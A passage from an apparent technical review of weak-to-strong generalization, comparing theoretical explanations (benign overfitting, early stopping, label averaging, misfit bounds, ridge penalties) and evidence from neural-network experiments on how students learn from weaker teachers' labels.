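It exaggerates the true coefficient when L_i is greater than 1 − 1/F and understates it when L_i is smaller. In high-variance directions, the exaggeration compensates for the student's shrinkage. In low-variance directions, the student would learn little of the signal and the rest would act as noise, so a smaller coefficient is better.

In the earlier example with one main direction, 10,000 small ones and 100 labels, a student trained on true labels has an excess risk of 0.027. The best teacher for this student has a main coefficient of 1.10 instead of 1, which the student shrinks back to almost exactly 1. This lowers the student's excess risk to 0.019, which is still higher than the teacher's 0.010.

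Training on a teacher's labels can also be better than training on true labels if the teacher has the correct coefficients but lacks some features. If the labels include the signal along direction i, that direction contributes F(1 − L_i)²λ_iθ*_i² to the student's excess risk. If they omit it, the student learns none of that signal, and the direction contributes λ_iθ*_i² instead. Removing the feature from the teacher therefore lowers the student's excess risk whenever (1 − L_i)² is greater than 1/F.

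For eigenvalues 1/i² and a very large d, F is close to 2. If the student has m = 1,000 labels, the best teacher exaggerates roughly the first 640 coefficients and understates the rest. A teacher that can only keep or remove features should keep about the first 990. Both cutoffs are proportional to m, so a student with fewer labels needs a simpler teacher.

Ildiz and colleagues conclude that a strong student can "benignly overfit the weak teacher". They mean that the student fits all of the teacher's noisy labels and still does better than it would with true labels, not that its excess risk goes to zero.

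True labels are the best choice in two cases. If the eigenvalues are equal, L_i equals 1 − 1/F in every direction, so the best teacher has the true coefficients. The same holds if m is greater than d, because the student then has no shrinkage to correct. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) also notes this second case.

These results show that some teachers' labels can produce a better student than true labels do. They don't show that training produces such teachers, since the best teacher's coefficients depend on θ*. In Ildiz and colleagues' image-classification test, students trained on a weaker network's labels performed worse than the model trained on true labels.

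### Scaling exponents

A constant-factor improvement matters less than a faster decline in error as the data grow. Suppose λ_i = i^(−α) and the signal's variance along direction i is i^(−b), with b between 1 and 2α + 1. If label noise is negligible, a minimum-norm model trained on m true labels has excess risk proportional to m^(−(b−1)). Ildiz and colleagues prove that even the best possible teacher leaves this exponent unchanged. They assume the noise variance shrinks at least as fast as the risk, since otherwise noise would dominate the error.

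Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find that a student can have a better scaling exponent than its teacher. Ildiz and colleagues compare the student with a model trained on true labels, not with its teacher, so the two results are compatible. The settings also differ, because Wu, Chen and colleagues allow the noise variance to stay fixed and use ridge regression on random features for both models.

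A model trained on n true labels that effectively learns the first k directions has a noise error of about σ²k/n and a signal error of about k^(−(b−1)). The best choice is k = n^(1/b), which gives a total error proportional to n^(−(b−1)/b). Under these assumptions, no method trained on n noisy labels can guarantee that the error falls faster as n grows.

A teacher with too small a penalty learns too many directions. If the number it learns, k, is proportional to n, its noise error does not go to zero as n grows. A student with a larger penalty and enough pseudo-labels can reach the best possible rate by learning only the first n^(1/b) directions from this teacher. For α = 2 and b = 3, increasing n a thousandfold cuts the student's error by a factor of about 100, while the teacher's error stays the same. If the teacher's penalty is already well chosen, no student can improve the exponent.

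The "strong" student can be the smaller model. With unlimited pseudo-labels, a student must have fewer features than its teacher to improve the exponent, because the number of features then limits how many directions the student learns. The student needs more features than its teacher when the teacher's main error is missing signal rather than noise. It can then improve the exponent for sufficiently smooth targets, even if the teacher's labels are noiseless.

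Fitting every pseudo-label works against the reduction in noise. If the teacher effectively learns k_T directions and the student k_S, with k_S smaller than k_T, the rates of Wu and colleagues give the student a noise error proportional to the larger of

σ²k_S/n and σ²(k_T/n)(k_S/m).

The second expression is the teacher's noise error times the fraction of it that the student learns from m pseudo-labels. With power-law eigenvalues, a student that fits every pseudo-label has k_S proportional to m, so its noise error is proportional to the teacher's. The student can therefore improve on the teacher by a constant factor, like the factor α − 1 above, but cannot improve the exponent. The paper's discussion lists students with very small penalties among those that improve the exponent, but this conflicts with the paper's condition that k_S grow more slowly than m.

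A student could satisfy that condition and still fit every label if its features had a long, nearly flat tail, because the tail would act as the penalty. A fixed power law has no such tail, so the student needs an explicit penalty or a limited number of features. It then does not fit all of the teacher's errors.

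## Explanations in which the student does not fit the teacher's errors

Several groups of researchers explain weak-to-strong learning by arguing that the student does not fit the teacher's errors. Such a student does not need a long tail of low-variance directions to absorb those errors. The explanations differ in what prevents the fit: a short training run, too many labels for the number of features, a limited set of functions to choose from, or an explicit penalty.

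### Stopping before the student copies its teacher

Medvedev and colleagues model teacher and student as two-layer networks. The first layer is random and fixed, so each unit in it computes a random feature, and training changes only the coefficients on these features. The teacher has few units and learns from unlimited noiseless labels until it reaches the lowest squared error its units allow. The student has far more units, starts with all coefficients at zero, and learns from unlimited pseudo-labels.

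A very wide student trained by gradient descent with small steps for time t learns a fraction 1 − e^(−λ_i t) of the teacher's coefficient along direction i. It learns high-variance directions first, but every fraction approaches 1 as training continues, so a student trained to convergence copies its teacher. With unlimited pseudo-labels, a student with zero training error agrees with the teacher everywhere. The tail cannot prevent this, because its implicit penalty, γ/m, is zero when m is infinite.

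One of the paper's theorems uses a spectrum similar to this example, where one direction has variance 1 and another 1,000 have variance 0.01. The target lies entirely along the first direction. The teacher has 100 units, and each mixes the main direction with all the small ones, so the teacher learns a main coefficient of 0.92 instead of 1 and spurious coefficients along the small directions. Formulas from a follow-up by Oliveira and Paquette give the student's error at different times, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1.

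| Training time t | Share learned of the main coefficient | Share learned of the spurious coefficients | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.18 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 7% | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.083, the same as the teacher's |

At the best time, about t = 7, the student has fitted hardly any of the teacher's spurious coefficients, and its mean squared error on its own training labels is still about 0.066. Most of its remaining error on the true task comes from repeating the teacher's main coefficient of 0.92. This part of the error is 0.0069, the square of the teacher's error, just as the student's error was (1 − η)² in the earlier example.

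Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error can be as small as the square of the teacher's, up to logarithmic factors, when the units are linear. For ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, they prove an exponent of 1.49 instead of 2, assuming that the features behave like Gaussian features. Their simulations gave an exponent of 1.85. Under a similar assumption, Oliveira and Paquette obtain an exponent of 2 for ReLU units if the target is a polynomial pattern of a single degree. If the target mixes several degrees, the improvement can be smaller, because the student learns the components at different speeds and no single stopping time is best for all of them.

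### Averaging over more labels than features

Dong and colleagues assume that both models can express the task almost perfectly, so that the teacher's error comes mainly from noise in its n true labels. The teacher's features span d_w directions and the student's span d_s, with an overlap of d_o. Both models use least squares without a penalty. For Gaussian features and label noise of variance σ², the errors due to noise are

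teacher: σ² d_w/(n − d_w − 1),

student: σ² (d_o + (d_s/m)(d_w − d_o))/(n − d_w − 1).

When n is much larger than d_w, the denominator is close to n, so the paper's introduction uses n instead. With d_s = 10, d_w = 50, d_o = 5, n = 200 and m = 1,000, the teacher's error is 50/200 = 0.25 times the noise variance. The student's error is 5/200 + (10/1,000)(45/200), or about 0.027 times the noise variance. Using the exact denominator of 149 raises these values to 0.34 and 0.037 but leaves their ratio unchanged.

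In the five shared directions, the student repeats the teacher's error in full, however many pseudo-labels it has. The error in the other 45 directions is unrelated to the student's features, so it acts like independent label noise. Estimating 10 coefficients from 1,000 labels averages out 99% of that noise. Dong and colleagues give the example of recognizing a car's brand, where a student that relies on the logo can average out the mistakes of a teacher that relies on the car's shape. Some overlap is unavoidable in their model, because a task that both sets of features express exactly must lie in the directions they share.

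This student has no ridge penalty, but it does not interpolate. Ridgeless regression fits every label only if the features span at least as many directions as labels, and this student's features span 10 directions for 1,000 labels. Its mean squared training error is about 0.30σ², which is nearly all of the teacher's error outside the overlap.

The factor d_s/m and the term k*/n in the theorem on benign overfitting both come from the error in estimating a few coefficients from many noisy labels. If Dong and colleagues' student also had a long, flat tail of small variance, it could fit all 1,000 labels exactly and still make almost the same predictions on new data, because it would average the noise in the same way.

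In simulations with d_s = 100, d_w = 200 and an overlap of 10, the student outperformed its teacher when it had enough pseudo-labels. For moderate n, it also outperformed the same strong model trained on the teacher's n true labels. With an overlap of 90, it outperformed the teacher but not the strong model trained on true labels. When the label noise was as small as the errors from imperfect features, the student sometimes failed to outperform the teacher.

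### Students that cannot express the errors

In Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student chooses from a set of functions that need not include the teacher's. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and it must contain the target. All linear functions of a fixed set of features form such a set. The student is the member closest to the teacher in mean squared difference over all possible inputs. This smallest difference is the misfit, and the theorem states that

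student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The proof is geometric:

1. By convexity, the student could move a small step toward the target without leaving the set.
2. Such a step cannot bring it closer to the teacher, since it is already the closest member. The angle at the student between the directions to the target and to the teacher is therefore at least 90 degrees.
3. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to target is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which are the student's error and the misfit.

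If the set consists of all linear functions of some features, the two sides are equal. In the earlier example with η = 0.6, the teacher's error (0.40) equals the student's error (0.16) plus the noise that the student's features cannot express (0.24). If the student can express its teacher exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

A second theorem covers a student that minimizes its error on m pseudo-labels instead of on all possible inputs. It adds a term proportional to (complexity/m)^(1/4), where the complexity measures the richness of the set. The term is small only when there are far more labels than the student could fit if they were arbitrary, so the theorem is of little use for interpolating students. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the losses common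 in classification and relaxes the convexity requirement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a similar gain by requiring the student to be close to an average over the possible teachers, instead of assuming that it is the closest member of a convex set.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an explanation for classification based on neighbouring inputs, such as a film review and its paraphrases. Suppose the student gives most inputs the same label as their neighbours, and the inputs that the teacher labels wrongly have many neighbours that it labels correctly. If the student copied a wrong label, it would also get the neighbours wrong and so disagree more with the teacher.

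Let α be the teacher's error rate within one true class. The expansion c measures how well the two groups connect: a large enough set containing a share s of the correctly labelled inputs must have neighbours that make up more than a share cs of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student agrees with the teacher often enough and always gives neighbours the same label, then

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c).

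The student therefore outperforms the teacher if it disagrees with the teacher on less than 1.5cα of the inputs. A further term allows for inputs whose neighbours get different labels.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a teacher that classified film reviews by counting the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student was a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained language model, and it could not fit the teacher's labels exactly. The teacher mislabelled 11% of negative reviews and the student disagreed with it on 12%, but the student's error rate was 4%. On positive reviews, where the measured expansion was lower, the student's error rate was 35%, slightly above the teacher's 33%. A student whose features were simple word counts could reproduce the teacher's rule exactly, and would then make the same errors.

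One objection is that a student unable to express its teacher's function is not clearly the stronger model. In Dong and colleagues' example, the student has fewer feature directions than the teacher, 10 against 50. Charikar and colleagues define strength by the quality of a model's features, and they found that with few pretraining samples the less expressive model can have better features. This answers the objection by definition, but it leaves open the case that worried Burns and colleagues, in which future models represent human mistakes very well. The misfit and the gain could then both be small.

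### A stronger penalty than the teacher's

A student can also improve by correcting a teacher that used too small a ridge penalty. In Moniri and Hassani, in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), both models have the same d features, all of variance 1, and the true coefficients are random with an expected squared length of 1. With the penalty applied to the average squared error, the best penalty for the teacher is σ²d/n. They prove three results for large n, m and d:

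- If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, no ridge student outperforms it.
- If it is below this value and m is greater than d, every sufficiently small positive penalty gives a better student.
- If it is below this value but m is less than d, a better student may not exist. If one does, its penalty has to lie in a certain range, which can exclude zero.

For example, suppose that σ² = 0.8, n = 2d and the teacher has no penalty. Its excess risk is 0.80, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Their formulas give the student's excess risk:

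| | m = 2d | m = d/2 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Best penalty | 0.51 | 0.75 |

With m = d/2, the student improves on its teacher only for penalties between about 0.26 and 3.9. A teacher with the best penalty would have an excess risk of 0.37, so the student corrects only part of the teacher's mistake.

Moniri and Hassani explain the right-hand column by saying that an overparameterized student loses information and needs more regularization to compensate. That is correct in their model, where all eigenvalues are equal. But when eigenvalues are unequal, Zeinalpour and Najafi's students can benefit from losing information without any regularization, so the explanation is not a general argument against interpolating students.

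A student can outperform even a teacher with the best penalty if the student's penalty is weaker along a direction close to the true coefficients. Moniri and Hassani interpret such a penalty as the result of better pretraining. In a third, nonlinear model, the student has already learned a hard part of the task and learns only an easy part from the teacher. They prove that a single training step teaches the student the easy part without erasing the hard part, and they warn that too much training on the teacher's labels could erase the hard part.

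### A limit on the improvement in squared error

In the first example above, the student's error was close to the square of the teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a broad class of students cannot do much better. Let L_T and L_S be the teacher's and student's mean squared errors, and let the target f* have a mean square of 1, so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

The proof requires both models to be "shrinkage optimal", which means that multiplying a model's predictions by a number between 0 and 1 would not bring them closer to what it was trained to predict. For the teacher f_T that is the target, and for the student f_S it is the teacher. Writing ‖f‖² for the mean square of f, a slightly weaker version of the limit takes three steps:

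1. If shrinking does not help the teacher, then E[f_T f*] ≥ ‖f_T‖². Substituting this into L_T = ‖f_T‖² − 2E[f_T f*] + 1 gives ‖f_T‖² ≤ 1 − L_T. A teacher with a large error therefore makes small predictions.
2. In the same way, ‖f_S‖² ≤ E[f_S f_T] ≤ ‖f_S‖‖f_T‖, so the student's predictions are no larger than the teacher's.
3. A function of size at most √(1 − L_T) is at least 1 − √(1 − L_T) away from a target of size 1. Hence L_S ≥ (1 − √(1 − L_T))² ≥ L_T²/4.

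A more careful argument raises the bound to

L_S ≥ (√(1 + 3L_T) − √(1 − L_T))²/4 ≥ (3/4)L_T².

The student's error is at least 0.009 when the teacher's is 0.1, and at least 0.65 when the teacher's is 0.9, so a teacher that has barely learned anything cannot produce a student with a small squared error. A chain of students, each trained by the one before, is still subject to the weaker bound, because step 2 applies to every student in the chain.

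The limit holds for any features, including pretrained ones, and for early stopping, convex penalties and convex sets of functions. With early stopping, training must start from zero; otherwise, the penalty or set must be centred on zero in the corresponding sense. A student whose coefficients start from good pretrained values can do better.

It also requires that shrinking the teacher's predictions would not reduce the teacher's error, but shrinking usually helps a teacher that has fitted label noise. If the target in Dong and colleagues' example has the same variance as the noise, then with the exact formula the teacher's error is 0.34 and the limit would be 0.09, but the student's error is 0.037. The teacher's predictions are too large because they are the target plus an unrelated error. Scaling them down by a quarter would lower the teacher's error to 0.25 but raise the student's to 0.084,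 because the student averages out most of the noise but reproduces all of the shrinkage.

Wu and Sahai's near-random teacher fails the same requirement. Its pseudo-labels are +1 or −1, and at 60% accuracy their squared error is 1.6. Multiplying them by 0.2 would lower the error to 0.96. The student also fits only m inputs, whereas the condition on the student concerns all possible inputs.

Even if one rescaled the labels and the limit applied, it would not contradict their theorem. If the teacher's error were 0.96, the student's squared error would be at least 0.78, but the signs of the student's scores could still all be correct.

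### Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

Neither the student's error on new data nor its disagreement with the teacher there can identify the mechanism. An interpolating student with a long tail and a penalized student without one can make nearly the same predictions on new data. The theorems of Charikar and colleagues and of Lang and colleagues concern disagreement over all possible inputs, and a student that fits every training label can still disagree with its teacher on other inputs.

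Training error on the wrong pseudo-labels is more informative. Researchers usually have the true labels of the student's training inputs, so they can check how often the student reproduces the teacher's mistakes on those inputs and how often it does so on new ones. In the example with η = 0.6, the interpolating student's mean squared disagreement with its teacher is 0 on training inputs and 0.24 on new ones. In Dong and colleagues' example, it is about 0.30σ² on both. Average training accuracy is a poor substitute because a student can fit all the correct labels and few of the wrong ones.

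| Explanation | Fit to wrong pseudo-labels in training | Effect of training to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Benign overfitting | Exact | Student stays better than its teacher |
| Early stopping | Poor at the best stopping time | Student becomes as bad as its teacher |
| Averaging | Poor, as on new inputs | Gain remains |
| Inability to express the errors | Poor, as on new inputs | Gain remains |
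| Stronger penalty | Inexact | Gain remains while the penalty does |

A rise in the student's error late in training does not by itself rule out benign overfitting. In the earlier example of Wu and Sahai's model with 1,024 true labels, the interpolating student is 5 percentage points less accurate than an averaging student, which resembles one stopped early. It is still 13 points more accurate than the teacher. Longer training therefore loses some accuracy but keeps most of the gain, whereas under Medvedev and colleagues' explanation accuracy would return to the teacher's level. The useful comparison is between the teacher's error and the student's error after it has fitted all the wrong labels.

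The answer may also change with the number of pseudo-labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh et al., 2025) finds two mechanisms in the same nonlinear model. When data are scarce, the student either overfits benignly and succeeds or overfits harmfully and fails, depending on the amount of data. When data are abundant, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can make it worse. An experiment would therefore have to repeat both measurements at several values of m.

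## Evidence from neural networks

If benign overfitting explains weak-to-strong learning in practice, students should reproduce their teachers' mistakes on the training inputs and mostly avoid them on new ones. Burns and colleagues made the first relevant measurements in 2023, all on new inputs. They found that students repeat many of their teachers' mistakes on these inputs, and that longer training often makes this worse.

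### Overfitting within a single pass through the data

Burns and colleagues pointed out that a student can begin copying its teacher before it has seen any example twice, since a student that fits unlimited pseudo-labels perfectly is a copy of its teacher. They tested this on reward modelling, where each student passed through its data once. Accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout training when the student was only somewhat larger than its teacher, but when the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the pass.

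"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures the damage from overfitting by using the true test labels to pick the best stopping point for each student. This shows what perfect timing would gain, but it is not a usable method because the student is supposed to learn without true labels. On reward modelling, stopping at the best point added about 5 percentage points to a performance gap recovered (PGR) of roughly 10%. On the language classification tasks, where training lasted up to two passes over the data, it added about 15 points compared with the end of training. Stopping according to the teacher's labels on held-out inputs, which requires no true labels, recovered only about a third of that gain.

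During a single pass, the student sees each wrong label only once, so this decline on other inputs must come from learning some of the teacher's errors as a pattern rather than from memorization in the usual sense. This is the harmful kind of overfitting. Even so, students almost always outperformed their teachers by the end of training. One or two passes are probably too few to fit every wrong label, so these runs provide little evidence about a student that has done so.

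### How often students repeat their teachers' mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was high for all tasks and model sizes, and often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy.

On a yes-or-no task, this comparison has a simple meaning. Both numbers include the inputs that both models get right. Agreement also includes those that both get wrong, while the teacher's accuracy includes those that only the student gets wrong. Hence

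agreement − teacher's accuracy = share both get wrong − share only the student gets wrong.

If the student agrees with its teacher more often than the teacher is right, more than half of the student's mistakes are ones the teacher also makes. For example, suppose the teacher is right on 70% of inputs, the student is right on 80%, and they agree on 85%. Then both are wrong on 17.5% of inputs, only the student is wrong on 2.5%, and the student corrects the teacher's mistake on 12.5%.

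The loss term that rewards confidence reduced students' agreement with their teachers, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which means the student corrected more of its teacher's errors than it repeated.

Larger students agreed less with the teacher's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy those errors. The trend also appeared in chess, where students trained for five passes over 50,000 puzzles without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. In a separate test with different kinds of errors, students performed better when the errors were harder to imitate.

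Under that explanation, the student would not fit the errors, but agreement on test inputs cannot establish this. Only agreement on the training inputs would show whether larger students also fit fewer of the errors in their training labels.

Another of their experiments shows that a student doesn't need to fit a large set of wrong labels. Instead of fine-tuning the student, they put five examples with the teacher's labels into its prompt. On average over seven language tasks, the largest students did about as well this way as with plain fine-tuning, or better. The prompt does not change the model's weights, so much of what the student needs must already be in those weights. In chess, some students fine-tuned on labels from much weaker teachers ended up worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

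### Later results on language models

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models overfit significantly to wrong labels from weak ones. The paper tests three series of language models on two mathematics benchmarks. Discarding examples with wrong labels leaves lower-quality questions, and the student then generalizes poorly to hard ones. Improving both the labels and the questions raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) considerably, to 100% in some models. This gain suggests that fitting wrong labels harms the student, although part of it may come from the better questions.

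In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on the number of teacher labels. They trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text. Each student learned only from its teacher's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). They scored models by cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives the actual next token a high probability.

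Students larger than their teachers could reach a lower cross-entropy than the teachers. But when Busbridge and colleagues varied the number of training tokens from 8 billion to 512 billion, they found that with enough tokens the student's cross-entropy rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. Their explanation is that a larger student can represent the teacher's function, so it matches the teacher everywhere once it has seen enough of the teacher's outputs. They add that this does not explain why the student is better before that point.

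Zeinalpour and Najafi see the same pattern in this result as in their linear model, where too many pseudo-labels turn the student into a copy of its teacher. The patterns do match, but early stopping would also produce this one. A student that receives more tokens also trains for longer, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more labels from that of more training steps.

At the far end of the range, 512 billion tokens, the student also cannot be an interpolator with more features than labels, because even the largest model in the study would have about 40 tokens per parameter. Wu and Sahai expected the student to imitate its teacher under these conditions. The students also started from random weights, whereas those of Burns and colleagues were already pretrained on a large body of text.

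### A nonlinear student that learns its own features

In the linear theorems, the student's features are fixed and training changes only their coefficients. Oh et al. analyse a student that learns its features during training. Each input has three patches of d numbers. Two patches contain signals that depend on the class, and the third contains Gaussian noise with variance s² per number.

Each class has an easy signal, a fixed vector μ, and a hard signal, a vector that appears as either ν or −ν. A share p_e of the inputs contains only the easy signal, a share p_h only the hard signal, and a share p_b both.

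The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same linear filter to every patch and adds the results. Its responses to ν and −ν cancel out, so it can do no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. After training, it classifies nearly all other inputs correctly, so its overall error rate is about p_h/2. The student is a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units. Different filters can respond to ν and to −ν, so it can classify every input correctly.

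The student learns the hard signal from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals. The teacher labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, so the student can associate the hard signal with the correct class. On inputs with only hard signals, about half of the pseudo-labels are wrong, so the student learns little about the class from them.

A rough count shows when the student succeeds after fitting all m pseudo-labels:

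1. Training adds up about p_b m copies of the hard signal, so the response to that signal in a new input is about m p_b‖ν‖².
2. Training also adds up m noise vectors with positive or negative signs. Each has a dot product of about s²√d with the noise in a new input, so together they contribute about s²√(md).
3. The square of the ratio of the first quantity to the second is m p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(s⁴d).

This is again a ratio of survival to contamination, as in the linear classifiers. Oh et al. prove that it decides the outcome when data are scarce, which means that m is small compared with s²d/((2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖²). The student then fits its training labels mainly by memorizing the noise patches, and its training loss becomes as small as desired. Two outcomes are possible:

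- If m p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(s⁴d) is above a certain constant, overfitting is benign. The error rate on inputs with only hard signals falls exponentially as the ratio grows, and errors on the other inputs are rare.
- If the ratio is below another constant, overfitting is harmful. The overall error rate is at least 0.12p_h.

Despite the word "harmful", the second bound still allows the student to improve on the teacher. The teacher's error rate is about 0.5p_h, and a student at the bound would make about a quarter as many mistakes. The theorem proves only that the student's error stays proportional to the teacher's. The benign case also requires inputs with both signals to be considerably more common than inputs with only hard signals.

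When data are abundant, the student learns the signals faster than it can memorize the noise. Oh et al. prove that at a suitable early time it predicts the true label of every training input, even where the pseudo-label is wrong. Its error on new inputs is then small. They suggest, without proof, that once the correct labels fit well, they barely influence further training, so the wrong ones dominate and the student may unlearn the hard signal.

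The simulation of all three outcomes used d = 2,000, noise of variance 0.01, signal lengths of 0.4 and 0.35, and shares of 0.4 for easy signals only and 0.3 for each of the other types. The teacher's accuracy was 85.1%, consistent with the predicted error rate of p_h/2 = 0.15. The second column gives the ratio from the count above.

| Pseudo-labels m | Ratio | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
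| 75 | 0.5 | Fits every pseudo-label; test accuracy stays close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 14 | Test accuracy rises later than training accuracy and ends above the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Test accuracy is nearly perfect early on, then falls as the student fits the wrong labels |

These runs illustrate the theory but do not meet its conditions. The theorem requires m to be far below s²d/((2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖²), which is about 114 here. The run with 2,000 labels therefore suggests that benign overfitting extends beyond the range in which Oh et al. prove it.

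They also tested real images, altered to separate signal from noise. Each image joined two handwritten digits that were either both odd or both even, and the task was to tell which. They dimmed the digits 4 through 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard signals, and replaced the border of each image with noise. The teacher was a small fully connected network trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a convolutional network. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in the third column.

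| Pseudo-labels | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% ± 4.0 | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% ± 1.3 | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% ± 2.9 | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% ± 2.7 | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% ± 1.2 | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts, but only the gain at 1,000 pseudo-labels is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Test accuracy alone is also not enough to tell whether the later decline comes from the student fitting wrong labels that it did not fit at first.

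### Predicting the student's error from its features

Xue and colleagues tested whether their theory predicts which teachers produce good students. Their measure, which requires no labels, is the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch a vector. In each of three experiments, they kept the student fixed and varied the teacher.

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | Part trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
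| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Linear output layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 embedding models | Two sets of moral judgments | Linear output layer |
| Qwen-7B, a general language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Entire model |

The last two rows cover 52 language models, including the two students. Xue and colleagues report a strong correlation between the measure and the student's error in all three experiments. They use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two quantities rank the teachers in the same order.

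The third experiment is the hardest test because fine-tuning changes the features. Xue and colleagues used the pretrained model's internal activations as a stand-in for fixed features. They tried 98 combinations of settings for each data set and reported the best, which inflates the result. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6, so tuning does not explain all of it. Among the smaller teachers, the measure predicted the student's error much better than the number of activations did.

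This supports the claim that the two models' features influence which errors a student repeats, but it is not evidence that the students interpolate. In the theory, P_s for a given total penalty is the same whether or not the student fits every label. Xue and colleagues estimate P_s using a single number for the combined effect of the explicit penalty, the implicit penalty and early stopping.

Interpolation is unlikely in at least two of the experiments, because the MolBERT student had an explicit penalty on its coefficients and Qwen-7B was trained for only one pass through its data. Part of the correlation may also arise simply because a teacher with better features makes fewer mistakes, which would help any student.

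### Students compared with models trained on true labels

Ildiz and colleagues proved that some teachers' labels can train a student better than true labels do. They looked for this effect on CIFAR10 by fine-tuning ResNet-50, a large pretrained image network, on labels from each of three small convolutional networks of different sizes. The student was more accurate than its teacher in every case, but never as accurate as the same network fine-tuned on true labels.

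Ildiz and colleagues attribute this to the teachers' failure to select features in the way the theory requires. That explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the theory concerns linear models with known eigenvalues. More fundamentally, the theorem on omitted features assumes that the teacher has the correct coefficients for every feature it keeps, while a small network trained on limited data also makes other mistakes. The student's advantage over its teachers also has many possible explanations, because the student had pretraining that they lacked.

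Results in language modelling are more mixed. In one set of runs by Busbridge and colleagues, with 20 tokens per parameter, a student with 198 million parameters did better with every teacher tested than when it learned from the text directly. A student with 1.82 billion parameters did so only with teachers trained on the largest computing budget. A likely reason teachers can help is that the next token in a text is a noisy label, since it is only one of several plausible tokens, while a teacher's probabilities also cover the alternatives. Most photographs of cars and dogs have only one correct class, which leaves less noise for a teacher to remove. Given enough data or computing power, training on the text was at least as good as learning from a teacher.

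### When fine-tuning resembles linear regression

Linear theory applies exactly to a linear output layer on a frozen model, and approximately to full fine-tuning that barely changes the weights. Let f(x; θ₀) be the pretrained model's output for input x, where θ₀ holds its weights, and let Δ be the change in the weights. If Δ is small, then

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)ᵀΔ,

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. The right-hand side is linear in Δ, with g(x) as the features. There is one feature per weight, so a model with seven billion weights has far more features than any usual fine-tuning set has labels. Gradient descent on the squared error then finds the smallest Δ that fits the labels minus the pretrained model's own predictions. The student thus starts from what it already knows, not from zero as in most of the linear theorems.

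The approximation holds only if g(x) stays nearly constant during training. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, and the output u·v·x has gradient features vx and ux. If both weights start at 10, raising the slope uv from 100 to 101 takes a change of about 0.05 in each weight, and the features change by 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, raising the slope by the same amount takes them to about 1.005, and the features grow tenfold. Only the first network therefore behaves like a linear model.

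Xue and colleagues state that fine-tuning of language models largely meets this condition, citing Malladi and colleagues (2023). Their own experiment with Qwen-7B is indirect support at best, because they used activations rather than gradients as features. Predictions were worse when they used only the last layer's features, which they suggest is probably due to complex interactions between layers during fine-tuning. A more direct test would compare the gradients before and after fine-tuning, or train the linear approximation on the same pseudo-labels and compare its predictions with those of the fine-tuned model.

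The approximation is especially likely to fail when the student fits wrong labels. The smallest tail coefficients that fit an error vector e have a squared length of about ‖e‖²/γ, which grows with the number and size of the errors. A short run at a low learning rate may leave the features almost unchanged, but a run long enough to fit every wrong label may not. Evidence from short runs of this kind therefore does not carry over to students that fit every wrong label, which are the ones benign overfitting concerns.

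Even with fixed features, benign overfitting requires a spectrum with a long tail that can absorb the teacher's errors. Without one, the student either leaves the errors unfitted or repeats them on new inputs. Xue and colleagues remark that the representations in deep networks commonly have a low-rank structure, in which a few directions contain most of the variance. For full fine-tuning, the relevant spectrum is that of the gradients g(x), which may have a longer tail than that of the activations.
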